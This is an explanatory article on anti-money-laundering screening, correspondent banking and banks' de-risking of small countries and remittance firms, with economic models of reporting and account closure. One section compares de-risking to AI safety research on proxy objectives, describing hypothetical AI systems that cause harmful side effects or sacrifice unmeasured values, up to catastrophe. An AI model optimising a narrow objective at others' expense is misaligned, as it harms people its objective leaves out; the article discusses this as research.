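# Automated anti-money-laundering screening and the loss of banking access for whole regions and groups

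## How banks screen for money laundering and why foreign payments depend on a few of them

Banks in most countries must check who their customers are and monitor their transactions, so that criminals cannot use the bank to hide what they earn. Software does much of the monitoring. A bank that fails to meet these requirements can face a heavy fine or criminal prosecution. Since the early 2010s, many banks have stopped dealing with whole categories of customers, such as banks in small countries, firms that send migrants' wages home, charities, and some migrant and religious groups. Bankers and regulators call this de-risking. It can leave people who are not suspected of any wrongdoing without an account or a way to receive money from abroad. Researchers dispute how much of the withdrawal anti-money-laundering (AML) rules caused and what part the software played.

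Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through transactions that make them look lawfully earned. A drug dealer might launder cash by recording it as a car wash's takings and depositing it in a bank. The total is hard to measure, but the US Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* (2022) cites a United Nations estimate of 2 to 5 percent of world output and an International Monetary Fund range of $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion a year. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules usually also cover terrorist financing, where the money may have been lawfully earned but its intended use is criminal.

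### The four duties

A bank must first identify the customer. For a person, it needs a name, an address and an identity document. For a company, it must also identify the people who own or control it. The bank must then assess how risky the customer is. Under the risk-based approach, its controls should match that risk, so a pensioner with one savings account needs lighter checks than a currency exchange that deals in cash all day.

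The third duty is transaction monitoring. A large bank handles too many payments for staff to read, so it uses software that compares customers' payments with written rules or a statistical model and raises an alert when something fits a suspicious pattern. One rule might flag repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which US banks must report cash to the government. An investigator reviews each alert and dismisses most of them. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank's fourth duty is to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. It does not need proof. The bank must keep the report secret, even from the customer, which is one reason people who lose an account often never learn why.

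### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, writes the international anti-money-laundering standard. Its Recommendations, which FATF (2012) adopted in their present form and last amended in June 2026, do not bind banks directly. Each country writes them into its own law, and FATF assesses how well it has done so. Countries that fall short and commit to a plan for fixing the problem go on a list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", which outsiders call the grey list (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). A shorter, harsher list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. In October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects SARs, then told American financial institutions to consider FATF's view of a country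 when they review their own risk policies (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

National supervisors inspect banks and fine them. Prosecutors can threaten criminal charges, and in the United States they have obtained very large payments, including $1.9 billion from HSBC in 2012. FATF (2014) described such actions as responses to extreme cases in which banks had deliberately broken the law, sometimes for more than a decade. It added that the risk-based approach does not require "zero failure".

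Sanctions law is separate from AML law, although the same department of a bank often handles both. A government or the United Nations lists people, firms or states, and banks must refuse to deal with them or freeze their money. Sanctions screening software checks names and payments against these lists. FATF (2015) describes AML controls as risk-based and targeted sanctions as rules-based. A bank may apply lighter checks to a low-risk customer under AML rules, but it can't let through even a small payment to a listed person. The two bodies of law overlap in the accounts that foreign banks hold at American banks. The Congressional Research Service explains that, through these accounts, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 extends the duty to comply with US sanctions lists to some foreign banks. A bank that cites "compliance" as its reason for dropping a customer could therefore mean AML rules or sanctions.

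### One remittance, five firms

Suppose a hotel cleaner in the United States wants to send $200 to her parents in a small Pacific island state. She takes cash to a corner shop that acts as an agent for a money transfer operator, a non-bank firm that sends remittances. The shop checks her identity document and enters her parents' names, and the operator's software compares all the names with sanctions lists. The operator then messages its partner on the island, perhaps a chain of stores. The partner may pay the parents in cash within minutes, before any bank has moved any money.

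The operator still owes its partner the $200, along with the money for every other family the partner paid that day. It commonly settles such debts in bulk, and it needs banks to do so. The operator has put the cleaner's cash into its account at an American bank, Bank A. The partner keeps its account at an island bank, Bank C. Banks A and C hold no accounts with each other, but both hold one at Bank B, a large bank in New York. Bank B is a correspondent bank, which means it holds an account for a bank in another country and makes payments on that bank's behalf. Bank C, which depends on Bank B for foreign payments, is a respondent bank.

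The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a committee of central banks, describes a payment through a chain of three banks in *Correspondent banking* (2016). Bank A debits its customer's account and sends Bank B a payment message. Bank B debits Bank A's account, credits Bank C's and sends a message to Bank C, which credits the receiver. The international part of the payment consists of two entries in Bank B's books. Real chains can be longer, with more banks at either end, and two banks in the same country often use a domestic payment system for their part of the payment. According to CPMI, most remittance services that do not require the customer to have a bank account still rely on correspondent banking to transfer the funds.

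| Firm | Its own customer | What it sees of the $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Money transfer operator and its agent | The cleaner | Both names, her document, the amount |
| Bank A | The operator | Cash coming in, a bulk transfer going out |
| Bank B, the correspondent | Banks A and C | A bulk payment from an operator to a store chain |
| Bank C, the respondent | The store chain | Dollars arriving for the chain |
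| The store chain | The parents | Their names and documents, the amount |

All five have to agree to handle the business. If Bank A closes the operator's account, the operator has cash but no ordinary way to get it to the island. If Bank B closes Bank C's account, every dollar payment to Bank C's customers has to take another route, whoever sent it.

### What a correspondent bank can see

Bank B has not met the cleaner or her parents. If she had sent a wire from her own bank account, Bank B in New York would usually have received both names, but its staff would still not know whether $200 a month was normal for her or where she earned it. In nested correspondent banking, the final customer is even further from the correspondent, because several small banks without an account there send their payments through one respondent that has one.

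FATF does not expect a correspondent like Bank B to close this gap by checking the respondent's customers itself. FATF's *De-risking goes beyond AML/CFT* (2015) lists what a correspondent must find out about the respondent bank: its business, its reputation, the quality of its supervision, any past investigation or regulatory action, and its AML controls. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) explains that the correspondent then monitors payments through the respondent's account for anything unusual. When it finds something, it sends the respondent a request for information, which can lead to questions about a particular customer.

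Many bankers were not reassured. Some whom CPMI interviewed believed that they did have to know their customers' customers, and it was unclear when the duty arose and how far it went. They had some reason for caution. FATF's guidance is non-binding and leaves national authorities free to regulate as they see fit, and American authorities, unlike FATF, bring prosecutions. The Congressional Research Service notes that under the US approach a correspondent may be liable for a respondent's AML violations. The correspondent must also keep records of who owns each foreign bank it serves, and it faces civil penalties if it fails to end a relationship when the Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General orders it to.

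### Why one dollar account can matter to a whole country

Much of world trade is conducted in US dollars, and a small island state typically needs them to buy fuel and food. Dollar payments between banks ordinarily settle through accounts at banks with access to the American payment system. A bank elsewhere therefore needs an account at one of those banks, or at an intermediary that has one. The choice of banks was narrowing by 2016, when the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) found signs that dollar correspondent business was concentrating in US banks. Banks from other countries were withdrawing from that business but were still willing to make payments in their own currencies.

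Banks in small countries bring a correspondent little business, yet checking a respondent bank is expensive however few payments it sends. According to CPMI, the respondents losing service include those with too little volume to cover the cost of compliance, those in countries that look too risky, and those whose customers are risky or hard to learn about. A small bank on a remote island can fit several of these descriptions. If a country has three banks and all of them use the same New York correspondent, a single decision by that correspondent can cut the entire banking system's dollar link. The same can happen if two of the banks route their payments through the third's correspondent account.

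Total loss of access seems to be uncommon, though possible. The study summarised in the World Bank's *Are Global Banks Cutting Off Customers in Developing and Emerging Economies?* (2018) covered eight countries that had complained of de-risking. Local banks there generally managed with fewer correspondents or found new ones, sometimes second- or third-tier banks, and often paid more. Banks nearly lost access to the international system in only a few rare cases. That such cases were rare even in countries that had complained is some evidence that total loss is uncommon. The World Bank did find acute effects in some places, especially small island states, and Pacific institutions still consider the danger current. A Pacific Islands Forum report issued a warning in the spring of 2026, according to PINA's *Pacific financial system under threat as banking links shrink, Forum report warns* (2026).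 A month later, the Asian Development Bank was working to protect the region's access, according to PINA's *ADB, partners move to safeguard Pacific access to global banking* (2026).

### What de-risking means

FATF first defined de-risking in October 2014 as financial institutions ending or restricting relationships with "clients or categories of clients" to avoid risk instead of managing it. Two years later, its guidance referred instead to "entire countries or classes of customer", so dropping a single client no longer counted. Neither definition names a cause. FATF lists many, including low profits, damage to reputation and capital requirements, and says it is a misconception that de-risking is exclusively an AML matter. FATF has an interest in this question because it wrote the rules that critics blame.

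Other definitions of de-risking include its cause. *Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021) collects several. In 2018, the staff of a US House of Representatives committee defined de-risking as closing the accounts of "high risk", unprofitable or complex clients to escape legal liability and regulatory scrutiny. Scott MacDonald of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defined it as restricting services because of concerns about money laundering or terrorist financing. Anyone who counts closed accounts under a definition like MacDonald's assumes the cause before looking at the evidence.

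Nance and colleagues prefer to define de-risking neutrally, as ending or refusing service to a whole category of customers to avoid risk instead of managing it case by case. Only this definition leaves open how risky the customers are and why the bank made the decision. A bank that drops a customer purely because the account earns too little is not avoiding risk. FATF's 2016 guidance calls this "de-marketing", though from outside the bank it looks the same as de-risking.

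For years, the term "de-risking" belonged mostly to pension funds and investors, and it came late to the debate about money laundering. Nance and colleagues searched a large news database for texts containing both "de-risking" and "laundering", leaving out those about pensions. Of the 2,170 results, 96 percent dated from 2014 or later. The earliest relevant one was an interview of 30 May 2013, in which a journalist asked the head of FinCEN whether one of its rules had led banks to drop money service businesses. Thomas Curry, then the chief regulator of US national banks, first spoke publicly about de-risking in March 2014, and by June *The Economist* was calling it an accepted term. The practice began earlier, since the number of correspondent relationships was already falling in 2011.

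### Flagging, closing and leaving

Arguments about de-risking often run together three decisions that differ in who makes them and in what they cost the customer.

Transactions are usually flagged by software. The program raises an alert, an investigator spends some time reviewing it, and the customer may notice a delay or nothing at all.

People, such as a compliance officer or a committee, usually decide whether to close an account, though software shapes the information they see: a risk score, a count of past alerts, and the reports already filed. FATF's standard calls for closing accounts only case by case, where the bank cannot reduce the risk.

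Senior executives decide whether a bank should leave a country or a line of business. They weigh revenue from the whole category against compliance costs and possible penalties, without necessarily considering any individual customer's record. The World Bank concluded that de-risking is ultimately this kind of business decision, because global banks see correspondent accounts as high-risk and low-margin.

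In practice, these kinds of decision can be hard to tell apart. Managers who have decided to leave a sector can set the software to reject every applicant from it, which makes a policy that people chose look like an automated decision. A series of separate account closures can also look like a decision to leave a sector or country. The World Bank found that global banks dropped some local banks while taking on others in the same country, which is hard to reconcile with a judgment against the country as a whole. Some commenters on a draft of the CPMI report also said that correspondent banks had withdrawn after assessing the individual respondent bank.

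In the eight countries the World Bank studied, many local banks closed money transfer operators' accounts because they had received instructions not to serve such operators, presumably from their correspondent banks. An operator could therefore lose its account even if none of its remittances had ever raised an alert.

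## What theory predicts about a bank that minimises its own penalties

Authorities can fine a bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be money laundering, but the bank usually pays nothing if it reports an innocent customer or closes that customer's account. A bank that considers only its own costs therefore has reason to treat doubtful cases as suspicious. Economists have modelled how this incentive affects the reports a bank files, and a simpler calculation covers the decision to drop a customer.

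### Why higher fines can make reports less useful

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) was the first formal analysis of money laundering enforcement. The final version appeared in *The Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that his cries became useless.

The model has one bank, one government and one money transfer, which is either laundering or legitimate. Neither side knows which. Events then run in this order:

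1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a signal, suspicious or clean, that is right more often than not.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs it something. If it has not monitored the transfer, it has nothing to report.
3. The government sees only whether a report arrived. It decides how hard to investigate, and the harder it tries, the likelier it is to learn the truth.
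4. If the government successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Two of these assumptions matter most. The first is that a short report cannot convey everything the bank knew, so the government can't tell a report filed out of real suspicion from one filed just in case. The second is that the government fines banks for missed reports but not for needless ones.

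Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 10,000 transfers are laundering and that the signal is right nine times in ten. It marks 90 of the 100 laundering transfers as suspicious, along with 990 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. One in 12 of the transfers marked suspicious is laundering, compared with 10 of the 8,920 marked clean. Suppose also that monitoring a transfer costs the bank $10, a report costs $100, and the government uncovers 1 percent of the laundering that banks fail to report.

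The bank reports a transfer with a clean signal only if the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the $100 cost of a report. The chance that the transfer is laundering is 1 in 892, and the chance that the government finds out if it is laundering is 1 in 100, so the chance of a fine is about 1 in 89,000. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of about $11, and the bank does not report the transfer. A $10 million fine has an expected cost of about $112, so the bank reports the transfer and, for the same reason, every other one. The switch comes at a fine of about $8.9 million. If the fine is below about $230,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all.

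With a fine between those two points, the government receives 1,080 reports, of which one in 12 concerns real laundering, and it can concentrate its investigators on those reports. With a fine above the upper point, it receives 10,000 reports, of which one in 100 concerns real laundering, a rate it already knew before any bank reported. Takáts proves that the chance of a successful prosecution is then the same as if banks had reported nothing, and that society is worse off because the banks have spent money on monitoring and paperwork. As the fine increases, prosecutions rise and then fall back. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve economists use to show tax revenue falling once the tax rate gets too high.

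The argument holds with or without software, but Takáts warned that technology would probably bring the problem on sooner by making reports cheaper to file. If software cut the cost of a report in the example from $100 to $10, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached about $0.9 million, instead of $8.9 million.

No real bank reports every transfer, so in practice the claim is weaker: extra reports dilute the useful ones. Takáts found that in the United States, fines and reports rose from the mid-1990s, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the claim but is suggestive at best, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and the estimates Takáts used to argue that laundering itself had not declined are rough.

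A better test, from Italy, points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that inspectors had visited with changes at other banks. Inspections raised the number of reports, notably when the authority followed up with some kind of action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks therefore does not automatically produce useless reports. This does not refute the model, in which more pressure improves reporting up to a point, because Italian banks may not have reached that point. But a rising number of reports is weak evidence of crying wolf unless someone has also checked their quality.

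### Lower fines, or a fee for each report

Takáts mainly proposes cutting the fines. This contradicts a standard argument in the economics of crime, associated with Gary Becker, that penalties should be as heavy as possible. Takáts replies that the bank in the model is an honest informant, and that threatening it too much makes its reports less informative. A milder version of the proposal would promise banks with a good reporting record a period free of fines.

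The other remedy is to charge banks for each report. Every additional report makes the important ones harder to find, but this doesn't harm the bank that files it. A fee would give the bank a reason to file fewer. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of a report, and so double the fine at which the bank would start reporting everything. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without adding to the industry's costs.

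The model also implies, oddly, that the government should lower fines when laundering becomes more harmful, as it may after a terrorist attack. The government then investigates harder, so a missed report is more likely to come to light, and the bank's expected penalty rises even if the fine stays the same. Lowering the fine would keep reports informative, but the United States raised fines after September 2001.

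Takáts's measure of social welfare includes the damage from laundering, the cost of investigations and the bank's own costs, but not the harm to a person whom the bank wrongly suspects. The bank in the model also cannot refuse a transfer. If it could, the two remedies would affect account closures differently. Lower fines would give the bank less reason to over-report or close accounts. A fee per report would make an account that raises many alerts more expensive to keep, so it could reduce needless reports while increasing the number of customers who lose their banks.

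### The decision to leave, as a formula

A bank that considers only its own money keeps a customer if

R ≥ K + q × L

where R is the yearly fee income from the customer, K is the yearly cost of checking and monitoring it, q is the chance in a given year that the customer brings a penalty on the bank, and L is what that penalty would cost, including legal bills and lost business as well as the fine.

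Other papers use the same factors. *Evaluating the Impact of AML/CFT Regulations* (2016) identifies the size of fines and the probability of an enforcement action as two factors that lower the value to a bank of serving customers in high-risk industries. Brei, Cato and Worrell (2020), in *Credibility, Reputation and De-Risking in Global Banking*, model the headquarters of an international bank that cannot fully see what its foreign affiliate is doing and has to pay to monitor it. They consider what happens when monitoring becomes more expensive, when the affiliate looks less credible, and when its reputation suffers. These changes correspond roughly to increases in K, q and L respectively.

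In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a large American bank holds an account for a small bank on an island. The account brings in $60,000 a year, and checking it costs $40,000. The American bank estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a penalty costing $100 million, so the expected penalty is $100,000 a year. Keeping the account therefore costs $140,000 a year, which is more than it brings in, so the bank closes it.

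Suppose the people who use the account, such as families receiving remittances and shops paying for imported food, gain a benefit B of $2 million a year beyond the fees they pay. The bank leaves B out of its calculation, so it would make the same decision if B were $2 or $2 billion. The users lose B when the account closes. Economists call such a loss an external cost, meaning a cost of a decision that falls on people whose losses the decision-maker does not count.

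If the bank did count B, it would keep the account open whenever R + B was at least K + qL. Here R + B is $2.06 million and K + qL is $140,000, so the account stays open. Even this test favours closure too much, because a fine only moves money from the bank to the government, while the loss to society is the damage done by any laundering that gets through. On these figures, closing the account would benefit society only if the expected damage exceeded $2.02 million a year. Some accounts may do that much harm, but the bank's own calculation would not show which ones.

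| Case (invented figures) | Fee income R | Checking cost K | Expected penalty qL | Bank's gain from staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island bank, q = 1 in 1,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | −$80,000 | Leaves |
| Island bank, q = 1 in 10,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Stays |
| Smaller bank, q = 0 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $0 | −$10,000 | Leaves |
| Larger bank, q = 1 in 1,000 | $600,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $460,000 | Stays |

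The second row differs from the first only in the bank's estimate of q. With these figures, the bank stays only if it thinks the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 5,000. No bank can measure such a small probability for a single customer. It would need years of records on thousands of similar accounts, and penalties are too rare and too varied for that. So q is largely a judgment, and a remark from an examiner or news of a competitor's fine could shift it tenfold. Vague rules make q even harder to estimate. According to Takáts, American rules leave the word "suspicious" vague on purpose to keep launderers from planning around them, but this also keeps honest banks from doing so.

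The users gain $2 million, so in principle the American bank could charge $80,000 more to cover its shortfall. Banks sometimes do something like this. The World Bank found that local banks that lost a correspondent often paid more for the next one. But the families and shops don't deal with the American bank, so the island bank would have to collect the money from thousands of small customers, some of whom would switch to cash. And if the American bank's directors fear a criminal case, no plausible fee will reassure them. The formula therefore predicts both higher prices and closed accounts, and a study that counts only closures will miss part of the effect.

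### Why fixed costs hit small countries hardest

The checking cost K depends very little on how many payments a respondent bank sends. According to TXF News' *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*, a small bank with limited business requires as much compliance spending as a larger one, or even more. If the correspondent earned $10 on each payment, a respondent would have to send 4,000 payments a year to cover a K of $40,000.

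A bank in a country of 50,000 people may never send that many. In the third row of the table, the smaller bank loses its account even though its correspondent sees no risk of a penalty. Lower fines would not help it, but cheaper checks might, as might several correspondents sharing the work of checking it. The larger bank in the fourth row carries the same chance of a penalty as the island bank that lost its account, but is in no danger of losing its own. A correspondent trying to reduce its exposure can therefore drop the accounts that earn least while keeping others that are just as risky.

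In *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* (2015), a Center for Global Development working group similarly accepted that individual banks may be acting rationally. It objected that the rules appeared to have created whole categories of customers whose business could not justify the cost of compliance.

### The same problem in AI research

Researchers in AI safety study a closely related problem, in which a system pursues an objective that leaves out something people care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential paper on the problem, describes a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective doesn't mention the vase and breaking it gains a little speed. The designer could add a penalty for broken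 vases, but a room contains too many other things to list them all. The paper calls such damage a side effect, and treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for the real aim of avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for external costs. The bank in the worked example likewise destroys $2 million of benefit to other people to save itself $80,000, and it would do the same to save $1.

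Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this worry in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A robot receives an objective, the proxy, that covers only some of these attributes. Their first theorem says that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still reduce a missing attribute slightly to increase one that the proxy covers.

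The overall result might still be good, but the second theorem gives two further conditions under which it must eventually be bad. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Then optimising the proxy eventually takes overall value below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content and counts advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not diversity or the well-being of the community. In their example, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

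In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks the second shows only that the result would be terrible if the neglected attributes could fall low enough, which they may not be able to do. In one of Neth's examples, optimising the proxy leaves people slightly better off than when they started, because the neglected attribute reaches its minimum early. The theorem also assumes that value has no lower limit, which Neth finds implausible. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some neglected attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it falls to that minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now.

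This version is easier to apply to banks because it replaces a theorem with a factual question. We need to know whether people would be worse off than they are today if some group lost all access to banking, however much banks saved on penalties and checks. The answer is very likely yes for a remittance-dependent island, but it may be no for a single money transfer operator with many competitors. Neth also describes the missing attributes as parties to a negotiation whom nobody represents. This is almost literally true of de-risking, because the families who receive remittances have no part in a contract between two banks.

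Some of the theory's assumptions don't apply to banks, however. A bank's profit conflicts with its customers' access only when an account loses money. The bank gains by adding profitable accounts, so it has no incentive to cut off everyone. Customers who lose one bank may find another, which would limit the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the proxy never changes, but governments can revise the penalties they impose on banks.

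Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an objective can leave nothing out and still lead to very bad outcomes if it gives some things the wrong weight. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's AI agent includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet the agent may serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove only that such objectives exist and do not estimate how likely they are. The result matters for banks that care somewhat about their reputation for treating customers fairly. If the bank in the worked example valued its users' losses at 1 cent on the dollar, that would add $20,000 to the value of keeping the account open, but the bank would still close it. It would have to value those losses at 4 cents or more on the dollar to keep the account open.

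*The Policy Cliff* (2025) splits the true reward into the part used in training and a part left out of it, and argues that a policy can be perfectly rational given the first part and still fall short on the total reward. If the first part is the bank's profit and the missing part is B, this gives the exit formula.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once an AI system is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe and a suitably limited system does good. Banks are far less capable than the systems they have in mind, but a modest version of the argument applies. A bank that has never worked out its profit on each respondent will carry many loss-making accounts without noticing. When it installs better cost accounting,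 it finds those accounts and closes them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either preventing the system from changing anything its objective omits or repeatedly revising the objective. For banks, the first would mean something like a duty to keep certain accounts open, and the second something like regular changes to the penalties. Neth points out that revising the objective properly requires measuring what it left out. In 2015, the Center for Global Development judged the data on who was losing access to banking too weak to support conclusions about the system as a whole.

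### Four predictions

If banks decide roughly as the formula says, four things should be visible in the evidence.

1. Exits should rise when penalties rise. If q or L goes up while income and checking costs stay the same, the accounts closest to breaking even should go first. In the second row of the table, the bank tolerates a possible penalty of up to $200 million. Above that, it leaves. Banks under threat of enforcement should also drop more customers than similar banks that are not.

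2. Exits should follow the customer's category more than its conduct. Suppose a bank serves ten money transfer operators, each with the income and checking cost of the island bank. Nine have a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a $100 million penalty, and the tenth has a chance of 91 in 10,000. The average is 1 in 1,000, so a bank that can't tell them apart expects to lose $80,000 on each and drops all ten. If it could identify the dangerous one, it would keep the other nine and earn $90,000 a year from them. It will therefore pay for a closer review only if that costs less than $9,000 per operator. If it costs more, nine harmless firms lose their accounts because of the tenth. Software could push either way here. It might make the closer review cheap enough to be worthwhile, or it might score customers by country and line of business and so build the category into what looks like an individual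 assessment.

3. The losses should fall mainly on people with no say in the decision. A customer who can pay more, move other business elsewhere or complain to a minister gives the bank a reason to count its losses. The Center for Global Development expected the worst affected to include migrants' families, small businesses that need trade finance, and people receiving aid in wars and disasters. None of them is normally a customer of the bank that decides.

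4. Exits should fall when someone makes the bank count those losses. A subsidy, a legal duty to serve or a penalty for unjustified closures would all do this, provided it is large enough. In the worked example, anything worth less than $80,000 a year to the bank would change nothing.

### The rival explanation: low profit

Banks may close correspondent accounts simply because they earn too little. Nance and Tsingou (2020) made this argument in *Who's driving the ship*, a year before they helped to propose the neutral definition of de-risking. At the time, they used the term only for cases where the bank would have served the customer if it had not feared regulators or prosecutors, which excludes a bank that leaves because it sees no profit. They argued that ordinary business decisions explained the available data about as well as AML rules did.

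The two explanations are hard to separate because K is part of the profit calculation. Suppose that, of the $40,000 it costs to serve the smaller bank, $15,000 pays for ordinary things such as computer systems and staff, and $25,000 pays for checks that AML rules require. Without those rules, the $30,000 of income would comfortably cover the costs, so the rules caused the exit, even though the correspondent can truthfully say the account was unprofitable. If ordinary costs were $35,000 and the checks only $5,000, the account would have closed even without the rules. The two cases look the same from outside, and bankers may not distinguish them either. In a World Bank survey that Nance and Tsingou discuss, 95 percent of large banks named concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing as a reason for withdrawing, and 80 percent named lack of profit, so at least three-quarters must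 have named both.

The third and fourth predictions do little to help decide between the explanations, because unprofitable customers also tend to be poor, distant and without influence, and a subsidy will keep almost any account open whatever the bank's reason for wanting to close it. The first two are more useful. If low profit alone explains closures, they should not increase when penalties rise and everything else stays the same. Two customers that bring in the same income at the same ordinary cost should also have the same chance of keeping their accounts, even if one is in a country on FATF's grey list. A general fall in the number of correspondent accounts is not, on its own, evidence for either explanation.

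### Is a bank one optimiser?

The formula treats a bank as a single decision-maker, but people within a bank have different incentives. A compliance officer who approves a customer gets none of the fee income, but may lose a job or a career if the customer turns out to be a launderer. For the officer, R is zero and a personal version of L remains, so refusing the customer is always safest. The manager who sells services to foreign banks has the opposite incentive, and the outcome depends on who has more power inside the bank at the time.

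*‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*, a chapter that draws on South African research, discusses what drives banks towards "conservative" compliance, in which they do more than the rules require, and how this relates to customers losing their accounts.

A divided bank should still behave broadly as the four predictions describe, because bigger penalties strengthen the compliance department and nobody in the bank fights hard for a customer that brings in $60,000 a year. But a divided bank should also make mistakes that a single optimiser would not. It might drop customers that would have been profitable even after penalties, or one department might close an account while another opens one for a nearly identical customer. The World Bank's finding that global banks dropped some local banks while taking on others in the same country could be a sign of this, though careful case-by-case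 assessment would produce much the same pattern.

Fear of a very large loss can have a similar effect. The formula counts a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 million as a cost of $100,000. A board whose members think such a penalty could end their careers will treat that risk as far more costly, and will close accounts that are worth keeping under the formula. This fear is one possible reason if there are more exits than plausible values of q and L can explain. If so, ruling out the worst case would do more good than reducing the average fine.

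## What records show about monitoring systems in use

Banks publish very little about how well their monitoring software works, partly because launderers could use the information to avoid detection. Outsiders have to rely on the manual that American bank examiners use, interviews with compliance staff, surveys by banks' lobbying groups, official counts of suspicious activity reports (SARs), and documents released when authorities punish a bank. These sources show fairly clearly how an alert arises and what investigators do with it, but much less about how many alerts lead to a closed account.

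### From risk score to report

Suppose a woman owns a small restaurant, takes much of her income in cash and sends some of it to relatives abroad. When she opens an account, the bank gives her a risk score. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, describe this as a function that takes facts about a customer and returns a grade such as low, medium or high. One study they review used facts such as where clients lived and what work they did, and covered clients whom a Mexican financial institution had labelled high-risk or low-risk. Her country and occupation can therefore count against her before she makes any payments. The score often determines how frequently the bank rechecks her details and can also lower the thresholds at which the software flags her.

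A high risk score is a weak sign of wrongdoing. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 American banks by their own lobbying group, the Bank Policy Institute, counted about 2.36 million "high risk" customers. A median of roughly 6 percent of them were the subject of a suspicious activity report in 2017, and police followed up on 0.3 percent.

Monitoring software compares a customer's payments with a set of scenarios, which are rules with thresholds. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes a European bank that ran 70 to 100 of them. The FFIEC, a joint council of US bank regulators, gives typical examples in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, its examiners' manual for the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main American AML law. One rule picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another picks out smaller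 ones, of about $3,000, that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. If a restaurant owner deposits $8,000 in cash every Monday, she fits the first rule and the software raises an alert.

*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes how banks review the alerts their systems raise. Redhead, a former head of strategic intelligence at HSBC, interviewed 63 people in compliance, regulation, policing and related fields for the paper, which the payments network SWIFT's research institute published. Large banks commonly have three levels of review. At the first, junior staff, often new graduates in an offshore office, dismiss the obvious false alerts. One former investigator compared the job to "drinking from a fire hose". At the second, investigators examine the case more closely and may question the customer or another bank. At the third, experienced investigators, many of them from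 the police or the military, decide whether to recommend a report. The bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied also tested a machine-learning model that closed the lowest-scoring alerts automatically. The model cut investigators' workload by about 20 percent, and a separate team checked the alerts it had closed.

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it suspects that they involve crime, or if they have no apparent lawful purpose and it knows of no reasonable explanation. It doesn't have to identify the crime. The FFIEC manual calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The 30-day filing period starts when a reviewer finds the activity suspicious, not when the software raises the alert. If a restaurant's accounts explain its Monday deposits, for example, the case ends there. If the investigator can't find an explanation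 and never asks the owner for one, the bank may report the owner.

### How banks set the thresholds

A bank tests a rule against its own investigators' opinions, because it has hardly any known launderers to test it against. It does this by sampling cases on either side of the rule's threshold. In an invented example, a rule flags anyone who deposits more than $20,000 in cash in a month, and 1,000 of the resulting alerts come from customers who deposited between $20,000 and $22,000.

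- **Above the line.** The bank pulls 200 of those 1,000 alerts and finds that two led to a SAR. Raising the threshold to $22,000 would therefore save 1,000 reviews a month and lose about ten reports.
- **Below the line.** The bank picks 200 customers who deposited between $18,000 and $20,000 and so raised no alert. Investigators review them as if they had, and decide that one deserved a report. This suggests that the existing threshold is missing something.

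Whether to raise the threshold depends on what a missed report could cost. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey spent about $2.4 billion on AML compliance and reviewed about 16 million alerts, or about $150 per alert. That overstates the cost of a review, because the total also covers identity checks and much else. Even at $150, keeping the threshold at $20,000 costs $150,000 a month, or $15,000 for each report it produces. If a missed report carries more than about a 1 in 6,700 chance of a $100 million penalty, the bank saves money by keeping the threshold where it is. This calculation counts the investigators' time but not any effect on the 990 customers whose reviews led to no report.

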